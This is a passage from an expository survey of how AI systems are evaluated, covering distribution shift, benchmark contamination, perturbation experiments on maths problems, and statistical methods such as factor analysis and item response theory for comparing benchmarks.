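Some real shifts have the same effect. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from several hospitals, and models must say whether each image shows a tumour. The test images come from a hospital that contributed no training data and stains and photographs its samples differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals' images scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread.

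When artificial fog was added to CIFAR-10 images, classifiers' accuracies on the original and altered images fell almost perfectly along a line. For one kind of random noise, a line accounted for only 44% of the variation, but this rose to 93% when the researchers gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the images. They had predicted this improvement using a simple mathematical model, which partly explains the failures. But few people choosing an image classifier could work out in advance which kind of shift they will face.

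D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, examined one cause. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that score about equally well on the original distribution. Such models may still behave very differently on other data. They trained 50 copies of the network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made in training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's ordinary score did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated images.

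They found similar variation in a program that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. Ten copies, again differing only in random choices, varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. System B's two versions, the sound procedure and the stored table, are an extreme case of the same problem.

These results are compatible with a line that accurately relates benchmark scores to scores under other shifts. The ImageNet line covers models whose scores differ by tens of points, while the 50 copies are within a fraction of a point of each other. A benchmark can therefore be good at separating AlexNet from ResNet-152 without helping to choose between two copies of ResNet-152.

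A higher benchmark score can even be a sign that a program will do worse in use. D'Amour and colleagues mention a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious ones. Relying on the ink raises accuracy on photographs like those in the training data. But in a clinic where the program is used before a doctor has examined the patient, there is no ink, and a program that relies on it more will do worse. Researchers call a cue like this a *spurious correlation*.

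Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such reversals on Camelyon17. They took ten trained networks and retrained the last layer of each with different random seeds, for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher accuracy at the original hospitals tended to have lower accuracy at the new one. They also found reversals to some extent on four of five other datasets. The pattern disappeared when they plotted only the versions with ten passes, with all the networks on one graph, which may be why earlier studies missed it. A developer who keeps the version that scores best on the original distribution could therefore discard the one that would work best elsewhere.

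Errors in the training data can have a similar effect. In an experiment with coloured digits, *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that accuracy on old and new images rose together when few training labels were wrong. When many labels were wrong and colour was a less reliable clue in the new images than in training, higher accuracy on the old images went with lower accuracy on the new ones. Stopping training before the model memorised the wrong labels prevented this reversal.

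### Groups of cases hidden by the average

Models' average accuracy on old and new data can be positively correlated even when the correlation is negative for many of the new cases. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Across the models, accuracy on the four collections and accuracy on the fifth had a correlation of +0.86. The researchers then searched the new images for a group on which the relation reversed, and found one containing 55,000 of the 71,433 images, with a correlation of −0.60. The overall correlation was still positive because the positive relation in the remaining quarter was strong enough to outweigh the negative one.

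The reversal remained when Salaudeen and colleagues checked the group on models that they hadn't used in the search. This check matters because a search through 71,433 images might well find a reversed relation by luck. Random groups kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong gave a weak one, so the group isn't just a collection of hard cases. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, and on those with an enlarged central chest area. Such groups varied greatly in size between datasets. In a test that moved from photographs and paintings to sketches, the largest group with a clear reversal made up only about 6% of the images.

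In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Jarvis that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". Those percentages match the largest groups in which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. Such a correlation is a tendency across many models and doesn't by itself mean that the best one is the worst.

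Reversals also interfere with methods that predict accuracy on new cases without using the correct answers. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that current methods fail when groups of cases differ in a strong spurious correlation, though they work reasonably well on groups without one. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that under such a correlation, old and new accuracy follow a moon-shaped curve instead of a line, and agreement between models lies above that curve. Predicting accuracy from agreement would therefore probably overestimate it.

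Researchers disagree about how often the straight line holds in practice. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the line appears because popular benchmarks leave out the harmful changes in spurious correlations that they are supposed to test. That claim may be too broad, since the satellite photographs involve a change that really happened. But nobody has drawn a random sample of the shifts that occur in use, so the number of datasets where the line fits well doesn't give the probability that it will hold for the next shift.

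### School mathematics, rewritten

Language models may also have been trained on the test problems, which is known as contamination. GSM8K's school mathematics problems, for example, have been public since 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k, from human writers who used no language models.

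The comparison is fair only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. The researchers asked for new problems with the same mix of solution lengths, counted in steps, and discarded some until the sizes of the answers matched too. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two early language models whose training data predates GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

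The largest loss on GSM1k was about 8 points. Models in the Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy at almost every size, while the leading models of 2024 lost little or nothing. The rebuilt ImageNet test had lowered every model's score by a similar amount, but the loss on GSM1k depended on who had built the model, so two models with the same GSM8K score could be several points apart on GSM1k. Language models from different companies rarely share their training data, so this fits Miller and colleagues' finding that networks first trained on other data sometimes follow a different line from the rest when accuracy on new data is plotted against accuracy on the original test.

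Even the models with large losses weren't just reciting answers. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Contamination explains part of the drop in accuracy from GSM8K to GSM1k. Language models tend to assign a higher probability to text they have seen before, so Zhang and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to GSM8K's test problems. This probability had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the model's drop in accuracy. But one mathematics model with a large drop assigned the problems a fairly low probability, and the Llemma models had almost no drop even though their training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on its problems, by collecting training problems that resemble them or by releasing whichever version scores best.

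Zhang and colleagues consider two reasons why the leading models avoided a loss in accuracy. Their developers may have removed test problems from the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at mathematics that having seen the old problems made little difference. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a loss. It seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for just one of its models, so the researchers lean towards the second explanation. These models are all old now, so the result is weak evidence about whether today's developers overfit to today's benchmarks.

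### Searching for contamination directly

Other researchers look for test items on the web or test whether a model can recall them. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did both for six language models on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Their web search found close matches, with the answer, for 13.8% of 513 sampled questions. They also had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions to describe the key people or things indirectly instead of naming them, and the models' average accuracy fell by 7.0 points.

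This is weak evidence about how far contamination raises scores, because an indirect description can make a question harder even for someone who has never seen the original. The study estimates that contamination adds about 4 points, but it calculated this figure by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4 rather than measuring the effect. The results also show signs of errors, since DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original questions, barely above guessing among four options, and the results by subject imply an average fall of 11.5 points instead of 7.0.

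In another test, models filled in a word missing from a question, and Reddy and Karmakar counted a correct word as a sign of memorisation. But people can often guess the word from context. A retest on problems that didn't exist during training is better evidence, because it directly measures the difference in accuracy between old and new problems.

### Fresh competition problems

Keeping a retest uncontaminated requires either private problems or a supply of new ones. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first, promising to publish it by June 2025 or when three independent open-source models reached 95% on it. The harder benchmarks FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam also rely on private problems. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, object that outsiders can't verify results on private problems and that the owners have given only some organisations access.

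Balunovic and colleagues instead use mathematics competitions, whose organisers write new problems every year and check that they are original. They run models on each contest soon after it takes place, collecting four answers per problem. In 2025 they covered more than 50 models and 162 problems. They found strong signs that leading models had trained on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American contest, but the models could still solve new problems. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% on four 2025 contests with numerical answers. It scored 95.0% on that year's AIME, compared with 84.4% for the top 1% of human contestants.

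GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after those contests, so the problems may have been in its training data. *MathArena* flags such cases on its leaderboard. The method works best for models released before the contest, but developers release new models so often that a table of the latest ones soon consists mostly of models released after it.

A model's score on one contest can poorly predict its score on a similar one. GLM 4.5 beat the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models on AIME, by 93.3% to 90.0%, but lost to it on CMIMC, a university-run contest, by 71.3% to 85.6%. Some of this reversal may be due to chance, since AIME has 30 problems and CMIMC has 40. Balunovic and colleagues calculate margins of error as if a model's four answers to each problem were independent. For a model that scores 90% on AIME, this gives a margin of ±5.4 points. If the model always solves the same 27 problems,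 the margin for new problems of the same kind is ±10.7 points.

A model can also reach the right numerical answer without sound reasoning, by recognising a pattern or trying many possibilities until one fits. Balunovic and colleagues therefore had two human judges independently grade each proof that models wrote for the 2025 US and international olympiads, with points for partial progress. The best models scored slightly less than 40% on the international olympiad, compared with over 90% on contests that required only a numerical answer.

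That gap was measured on systems from 2025. AI systems have since become much better at writing proofs, so it shouldn't be taken as a limit on current ones. The olympiad problems required proofs, but they were also harder than most of the problems with numerical answers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of format from that of difficulty. To separate them, researchers would have to grade both the final answers and the full arguments on the same problems.

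## Controlled experiments that change one problem property

A controlled experiment can separate causes that *MathArena*'s comparison did not. Researchers copy a problem, change only one property, and compare the same system's results on the original and the altered copy.

Researchers can make a change that should not affect accuracy, such as renaming the people in a word problem. A consistent drop in accuracy then means that success depended partly on something irrelevant to the task. They can also make a change that should make the problem harder by a predictable amount. Suppose a system has a 99% chance of getting each step of a calculation right. It will complete 10 steps correctly about 90% of the time and 20 steps about 82% of the time. The extra chances for error in a longer calculation would therefore explain a fall to 82%, but not a fall to 40%.

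### Comparing matched pairs

Suppose a system attempts 100 sums written in figures, then the same 100 sums written as short stories about shopping.

| | Solves the story | Fails the story | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the figures | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Fails the figures | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 82%. If we treat the two scores as separate samples, the margin of error on the difference is 9.6 points, so the 8-point drop could easily be chance. But the system got the same result in both forms on 88 of the sums. Of the other 12, 10 went from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. If the stories made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. Calculating the margin from the pairs reduces it to 6.6 points. Pairing helps because the difficulty shared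 by both forms of a sum cancels out, as it does when two systems answer the same questions.

Measuring the effect of a change requires counting gains as well as losses. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 677 pairs based on GSM8K, 341 with new names and 336 with a different number format, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". It counts a "flip" when a model solves the original but fails the altered copy. This measure would count the 10 losses in the table and ignore the 2 gains. It can also be well above zero for a system whose results merely vary between runs. In *ComponentBench*, an agent's result changed between two runs on 17.3% of tasks, equally often in each direction, so almost 9% of the tasks would have counted as flips although nothing about them had changed. *Fragile Reasoning* reduces this problem by setting the temperature to 0, but small variations can remain.

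Judging a model by its worst result also makes random variation look like fragility. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) takes problems that a model always solves in their original form and rewrites them in seven ways, such as changing names, adding typing errors or inserting distracting text. It labels a success "robust" if accuracy falls by at most 10 points on the worst rewrite, and "spurious" if it falls by at least 25. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving every version, and a tester makes ten attempts at each. The model has about a 40% chance of succeeding in 7 or fewer attempts on at least one of the seven rewrites, in which case its success would be labelled "spurious". More attempts at each version would make this mistake less likely.

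### New names and numbers

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They then gave the 5,000 new problems to 25 models, along with versions that contained extra conditions or an irrelevant clause. These are the results for four of the models:

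| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | One extra condition | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 81.1% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Most models scored lower on problems with new names and numbers, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. Some of the published figures look like copying errors. Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version scored 50% and 33% on the original problems, but their averages on the changed problems are identical to the decimal.

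ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* makes two objections. One is that most of the variation could be chance. Phi-3.5-mini scored 88% on 100 original problems, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way, which covers the 5.9 points it lost. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the original score as exact in their significance test. They now accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they don't think extensive testing adds much to their main argument.

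The other objection is that the new problems contain larger numbers. In *GSM-Symbolic*'s example template, the total number of toys ranges from 100 to 500, but the original problem had 62. The critics measured how often two small models made mistakes in sums of different sizes. They estimated that, even if the models always chose the right operations, the larger numbers in this template would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by 4.5 points and Llama 3 8B's by less than one point. So a change that was meant to be neutral may have made the arithmetic harder, and by different amounts for different models.

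Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found larger numbers across the whole dataset. They retested 20 of the open-weight models, using a mixed model that gave each template its own difficulty. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change, and about one in 20 would by chance. They then tried four other prompt formats, two of which asked for a short program instead of a worked answer. For five of the eight models, the effect was no longer significant in any of these formats. The size of the numbers explained half of the remaining cases.

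With only 100 original problems, a loss of a few points is hard to detect reliably, so a non-significant result doesn't prove that a model lost nothing. But after the reanalysis, *GSM-Symbolic* is weak evidence for a claim about how language models in general reason.

In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) changed the numbers in word problems but tried to keep them small. They used a language model to turn each problem into a formula and choose new values, then calculated the new answer from the formula. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, making 72. In the altered version, she sells 30 and then a fifth as many, making 36.

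The experiment started with 1,885 GSM8K problems that GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, had solved, and kept the 732 altered versions that passed its checks. GPT-OSS solved 87.8% of the altered versions, DeepSeek-R1 70B solved 80.6% and Gemma 4 31B solved 74.2%. The reported drops of 12, 19 and 26 points are measured from 100%.

Only GPT-OSS had solved all the originals, so that starting point is wrong for Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Gemma 4 had solved 1,627 of the full 2,000, so its accuracy on the 1,885 was between 80% and 86%. If the 732 problems are typical of the 1,885, its real drop is between 6 and 12 percentage points. The same calculation gives DeepSeek-R1 a drop of between 1 and 7 points.

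The 12-point loss for GPT-OSS is probably too high as well. The test used only problems the model had already solved, some of them by luck, and it would fail some of these on a second attempt even if they were unchanged. Some altered problems may also be faulty, since the checks were mostly automatic. Changing the numbers probably still lowers accuracy in these open-weight models, but by less than the headline figures. GPT-4o lost only 0.1 points in *GSM-Symbolic* two years earlier, so the weakness was never equally large in every model.

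### Irrelevant clauses

The largest drops in *GSM-Symbolic* came from adding a clause that was irrelevant to the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Every model lost accuracy on problems like this, and Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7% to 18.0%.

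Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't release these problems, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) recreated them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable clauses, and adding them produced a drop in accuracy similar to the original one. But many of the clauses weren't clearly irrelevant. In one, officials had reclassified three of a basketball player's shots as two-pointers, which would reasonably change the points total. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the clauses to be irrelevant. On the problems with those clauses, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost between 0 and 2 points of accuracy, and none of the losses was statistically significant.

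The 2024 study also tested GPT-4o, and *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* used a version from that year. GPT-4o's accuracy drop therefore disappeared because the problems changed, not because the model improved. Part of the weakness that Mirzadeh and colleagues reported may have come from ambiguous problems.

However, GPT-5.5 may label a clause ambiguous for the same reasons that other language models mishandle it, so the filter may remove difficult clauses that a person would not find ambiguous. Filtering with a second language model kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12% and also left no significant drop, but the two models often disagreed. Human judges would be a better check. The clause about small kiwis, for example, seems irrelevant enough to most readers. A small effect could also go unnoticed, since a score of 95% on 117 problems has a margin of error of about 4 points. Still, a drop of 30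 points or more on clearly irrelevant clauses seems to be gone.

### Extra conditions and new solution methods

Other changes should make a problem harder. One *GSM-Symbolic* problem is to calculate the cost of a 60-minute phone call when the price per minute falls after 10 minutes. One harder version adds a second price cut after 25 minutes, and another also adds a discount on bills above $10. For many models, adding the second condition reduced accuracy by more than adding the first. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as further evidence that the models do not reason logically.

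If every condition added one step and the system had a fixed chance of getting each step right, each added condition would reduce accuracy slightly less than the one before. But Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that an extra condition doesn't always add exactly one step. A discount that applies only above a certain bill may also be harder to handle than another price cut. The number of conditions is therefore too crude a measure to show whether a loss is larger than it should be. o1-preview's accuracy did not fall with two extra conditions. It scored 94.0%, compared with 92.7% with none.

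*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses 279 of the hardest problems in MATH. Twelve PhD students wrote two altered versions of each, both close to the original wording. The original method still solves the simple version but not the hard one. All 18 models tested did worse on the hard versions. The accuracy of o1-mini was 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% on the simple versions and 78.5% on the hard ones. GPT-4o scored 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4%.

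These drops may have occurred because the new problems are harder, or because the models applied the old method where it no longer worked. One original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten are in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the altered version, three presenters are chosen in order, and the task is to find the probability that the second sits next to both the first and the third. Since the second presenter must be in the middle, the answer is a third as large, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated this as the original problem and answered 1/12.

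To see how common this was, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models, all to problems that the model had solved in an easier form. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or assumptions. The rest were ordinary mistakes, such as faulty algebra or missed cases. With only 20 answers per model, the true rate for o1-mini could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%.

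The simple alterations provide better evidence of memorisation, because some of the original problems came from MATH's training set and others from its test set. MetaMath-13B, a small mathematics model, solved 32.3% of the training originals but only 7.3% of their simple alterations. For the test problems, the figures were 5.2% and 7.8%. Both sets were altered in the same way, so the difficulty of the alterations can't explain why accuracy fell in only one. GPT-4o also lost more accuracy on the training problems (8 percentage points) than on the test problems (1 point). But Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost slightly more on the test problems, so prior exposure doesn't explain every drop.

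By early 2025, simple changes to MATH problems reduced models' accuracy less than they had before. Huang and colleagues note that an earlier experiment found relative losses of 58% to 80% on altered problems, far larger than most of theirs, though it tested different models. Their hard alterations need to be tested again on current models, which are much better at mathematics.

### Larger puzzles

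Puzzles offer a more precise way to increase difficulty. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg as needed and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten.

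Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, they also began to write shorter reasoning, even though they had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a limit on the models' ability to reason.

A sudden collapse in accuracy as discs are added to the Tower of Hanoi doesn't by itself show that a model lacks the right method. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so accuracy can fall sharply even if the model's reliability on each move stays the same. For example, a model that knows the method and has a 99.9% chance of getting each move right will solve the puzzle 88% of the time with seven discs, 36% with ten and 0.03% with thirteen.

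Lawsen (2025) raised two further objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. First, output was limited to 64,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). If each move takes about ten tokens, a full list of moves fits for twelve discs but not for thirteen. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that would generate the moves, models could handle fifteen discs. Second, a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the experiment had counted models as failing at impossible problems.

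*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) then repeated the tests on both puzzles. Models still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could answer in stages. Eight discs take only 255 moves, so the output limit can't be the whole explanation. On solvable river crossings, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. The reported collapse on river crossings therefore came from unsolvable problems, while the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi partly reflected a real limitation of 2025 models.

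### Unfamiliar problems

Some experiments try to change how familiar a problem is without making it harder in other ways. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested the claim that language models only recombine surface patterns from their training text. They described invented languages to GPT-4o, OLMo, a basic Llama model, and Qwen with and without extended reasoning, without giving examples of correct output. In one language, words consist of letter pairs that are rare in English.

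One experiment compared three requests, each run 50 times per model. The first asked for an ordinary English story, the second listed the rare letter pairs but still asked for English, and the third asked for a story in the language made from those pairs. The typical share of rare pairs in GPT-4o's output was 0% for the first request, 0.2% for the second and 57% for the third. The second and third requests contained the same list of pairs, so the list alone can't explain the difference between their results. Llama's outputs for those two requests were not reliably different. In separate translation tasks, some models gave answers that exactly matched the key.

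A search of eight large training collections for 19 distinctive strings from the tasks found only one of them, in unrelated contexts. The stronger models' success is therefore good evidence that they can follow an unfamiliar rule. It doesn't show how much unfamiliarity lowers accuracy, because the tasks have no familiar counterpart of equal difficulty. The requests also differed slightly in wording, and a copying error left two of the second request's three versions identical.

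It is also hard to be sure that a problem is unfamiliar to a model. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes Gemini 3.1 working on a logic problem written in bare symbols. The model recognised it as a disguised graph-colouring problem, a standard type in which connected points must have different colours, and reasoned about it in those terms. The problem's structure was still familiar without the usual words. Recognising that structure is impressive, but it is not the same as solving a new kind of problem.

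Familiar knowledge can also lead models to wrong answers. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, tested nine models on Chinese civil cases that courts decided after a new Civil Code took effect in 2021. A dispute usually falls under the law in force when the relevant events happened, so a case that reached court in 2023 may still depend on an older law. The models had to choose the right provisions and the right version of each. Every model scored above 70% on cases under the new Code and below 25% on cases under an older law, in samples of 100 cases of each kind, repeated four times.

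The two sets contain different cases rather than matched pairs, so cases under the older laws may be harder for other reasons. A better experiment would take one dispute and change only the dates. But the errors do suggest that the models favour the new law, since 69% to 94% of errors, depending on the model, consisted of citing the Code where an older law applied. The weakness was still large in GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which were leading models earlier in 2026.

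### The same problems in a different set-up

An experiment can also keep the problems fixed and change the test conditions, as Huang and colleagues did with the legal cases. The nine models scored at least 88% when asked which law a provision came from, and above 80% on the rules about when each law applies, so they seemed to have most of the knowledge they needed. The researchers then added a reminder to consider the timing of events and whether the law applies retroactively, without stating the rule or revealing which version was right.

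On the same older-law cases, the reminder raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from about 14% to between 47% and 50%, depending on how much reasoning the model did. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting rose from 24% to 42%. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from less than 3% to between 10% and 13%, so the reminder was far from enough for it. Much of the original failure of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 came from not using knowledge they already had, which a user could fix by adding one sentence to the prompt.

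The set-up made a similar difference to GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. In November 2026, ARC Prize verified a score of 70.3% in its standard set-up and 100% in one adapted for OpenAI's models. The model and the games were the same, so the gap of almost 30 points came from the software around the model. This gap was about four times GPT-6.2 Astra's 7.6-point lead over its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in the standard set-up.

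The perfect score shows that the model could succeed at the games it failed in the standard set-up, which had masked this ability. A company that can't adapt its software should still expect results closer to 70% on such games.

### Which property to change

A controlled experiment can only show whether a model is sensitive to the properties that researchers choose to change. Barker and colleagues list seven ways to alter a word problem, including converting units, adding distractions and merging two problems into one, but they tested only new numbers. A model that passed their test could still fail on any of the other changes.

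The effect of a change also depends on the rest of the problem. Changing the numbers lowered GPT-OSS's accuracy by up to 12 points on GSM8K and about 1 point on MAWPS, but did not lower it on MultiArith. The problems in MAWPS and MultiArith are generally shorter and more alike than those in GSM8K, so a tester who used only those two datasets would have concluded that new numbers hardly matter. Testing every combination of properties would avoid this mistake, but ten properties with two levels each would require 1,024 versions of every problem. Researchers need another way to find out which differences between problems are worth testing.

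## Statistical studies across many benchmarks and systems

Researchers can use published benchmark scores to study many differences between problems at once. If systems that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on another, a system's score on the first is evidence of how well it will do on the second, however much the problems differ. These scores cover hundreds of systems and dozens of benchmarks, so researchers can measure how often this happens without running new tests.

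### How closely benchmarks agree

The research organisation Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks that had at least five models in common, using *rank correlation*. This is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The median correlation across pairs was 0.73. At that correlation, if scores are roughly normally distributed, the better of two models on one benchmark is also better on the other about 77% of the time.

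The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. (One passage of Epoch's write-up swaps these two figures, presumably by mistake.) By the same calculation, the model that scores higher on one benchmark also scores higher on the other about 80% of the time within a category and 75% across categories. Prediction therefore seems only a little weaker across categories than within them.

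These figures probably make benchmarks look more informative than they are for someone choosing between current models. Newer models beat much older ones on almost any test, and Epoch warns that correlations tend to be higher when benchmarks cover a wide range of release dates. Suppose two benchmarks are unrelated among models released in the same year, but average scores on both rise together from year to year. If the standard deviation of the yearly averages is 1.5 times that of the models within a year, the correlation across all the models is 2.25/(2.25 + 1), or 0.69. But for two models released this month, knowing which scored higher on one benchmark would not help to predict which would score higher on the other.

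### Three factors, two or one

*Factor analysis* tries to explain a whole table of correlations with a few latent variables, called factors. In the simplest version, each system has a level *g* of a single factor, and its score on test *i*, measured in standard deviations from the average, is:

score on test *i* = λᵢ · *g* + a part specific to that test

The *loading* λᵢ is the correlation between test i and the factor. If the specific parts are uncorrelated with each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72, and the factor explains 81% of the variance on the first and 64% on the second. When no single set of loadings reproduces the correlations, the analyst adds another factor. *Principal component analysis* is a related method that finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between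 systems, then a second sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors, interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found one strong general factor. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Greg Burnham, Epoch AI, 2025) found one large component and a small second one.

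| Study | Systems | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, 31% and 17% by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by the general factor |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half by the first component |

The studies found different numbers of factors, but their results conflict less than this suggests. Burnell and colleagues allowed their factors to be correlated, and comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning, so their data also show a general tendency for models to do well across tasks. Ilić and Gignac found a second, weaker factor shared by tests of knowledge and reading. Burnham's second component was borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on it were good at computer-use tasks and poor at vision and difficult mathematics. The top five were all versions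 of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

The factors a study can find also depend on its tests. The language-modelling factor came mainly from four tests, most of which measure how well a model predicts the next word. The other two studies had no such tests, so they could not have found this factor. Among the early models that Burnell and colleagues studied, those trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, so a single score would have hidden both differences.

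None of the three analyses is strong evidence for an exact number. Burnell and colleagues had only 29 models, and they admit that their three factors fitted the data poorly, although a second method better suited to small samples produced a similar result. Ilić and Gignac had far more models, but nine of their twelve tests came from a single benchmark, MMLU, and they acknowledge that similar tests may have inflated the general factor. Burnham filled the gaps in Epoch's data by averaging the scores of similar models, which may have made the scores look more regular than they are.

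In Ilić and Gignac's data, subject labels were a poor guide to which tests correlated strongly. The highest correlation, 0.99, was between scores on a group of law, ethics and philosophy questions and scores on a mixed group that included marketing and computer security. The lowest, 0.35, was between two groups of questions from MMLU's elementary mathematics test.

Even a strong general factor leaves large prediction errors, because the typical error is proportional to the square root of the unexplained variance. If a factor explains half the variance, knowing a system's level on it reduces the typical error by only 29%, compared with guessing the average for every system. If it explains 66%, the reduction is 42%.

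### Item response theory

Factor analysis describes systems, but it doesn't say how hard any problem is. Item response theory estimates both at once. Its simplest form is the *Rasch model*, which has the same equation as NIST's basic mixed model. A system of ability θ solves an item of difficulty *b* with probability:

exp(θ − *b*)/(1 + exp(θ − *b*))

A system has a 50% chance of solving an item whose difficulty equals the system's ability. A system of ability 1 has a 73%, 27% and 5% chance of solving items of difficulty 0, 2 and 4. For a system of ability 3, the chances on the same items are 95%, 73% and 27%.

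Analysts have to estimate both the abilities and the difficulties from the results. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) describes a common way to do this. The analyst starts with a rough guess at each system's ability, such as the number of items it solved, and finds the difficulties that best fit the results. The analyst then uses those difficulties to improve the ability estimates, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. Once an item's difficulty has been estimated, the formula predicts the success of any system with a known ability on that item, even if the system has never tried it.

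Larger versions of the model include one or two more numbers for each item. *Discrimination* is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A negative value means that better systems fail the item more often, which can be a sign that the answer key is wrong. The *guessing* parameter is the chance that a very weak system succeeds. With four answer options it might be 0.25, which would raise the earlier 0.05 chance of success to 0.29.

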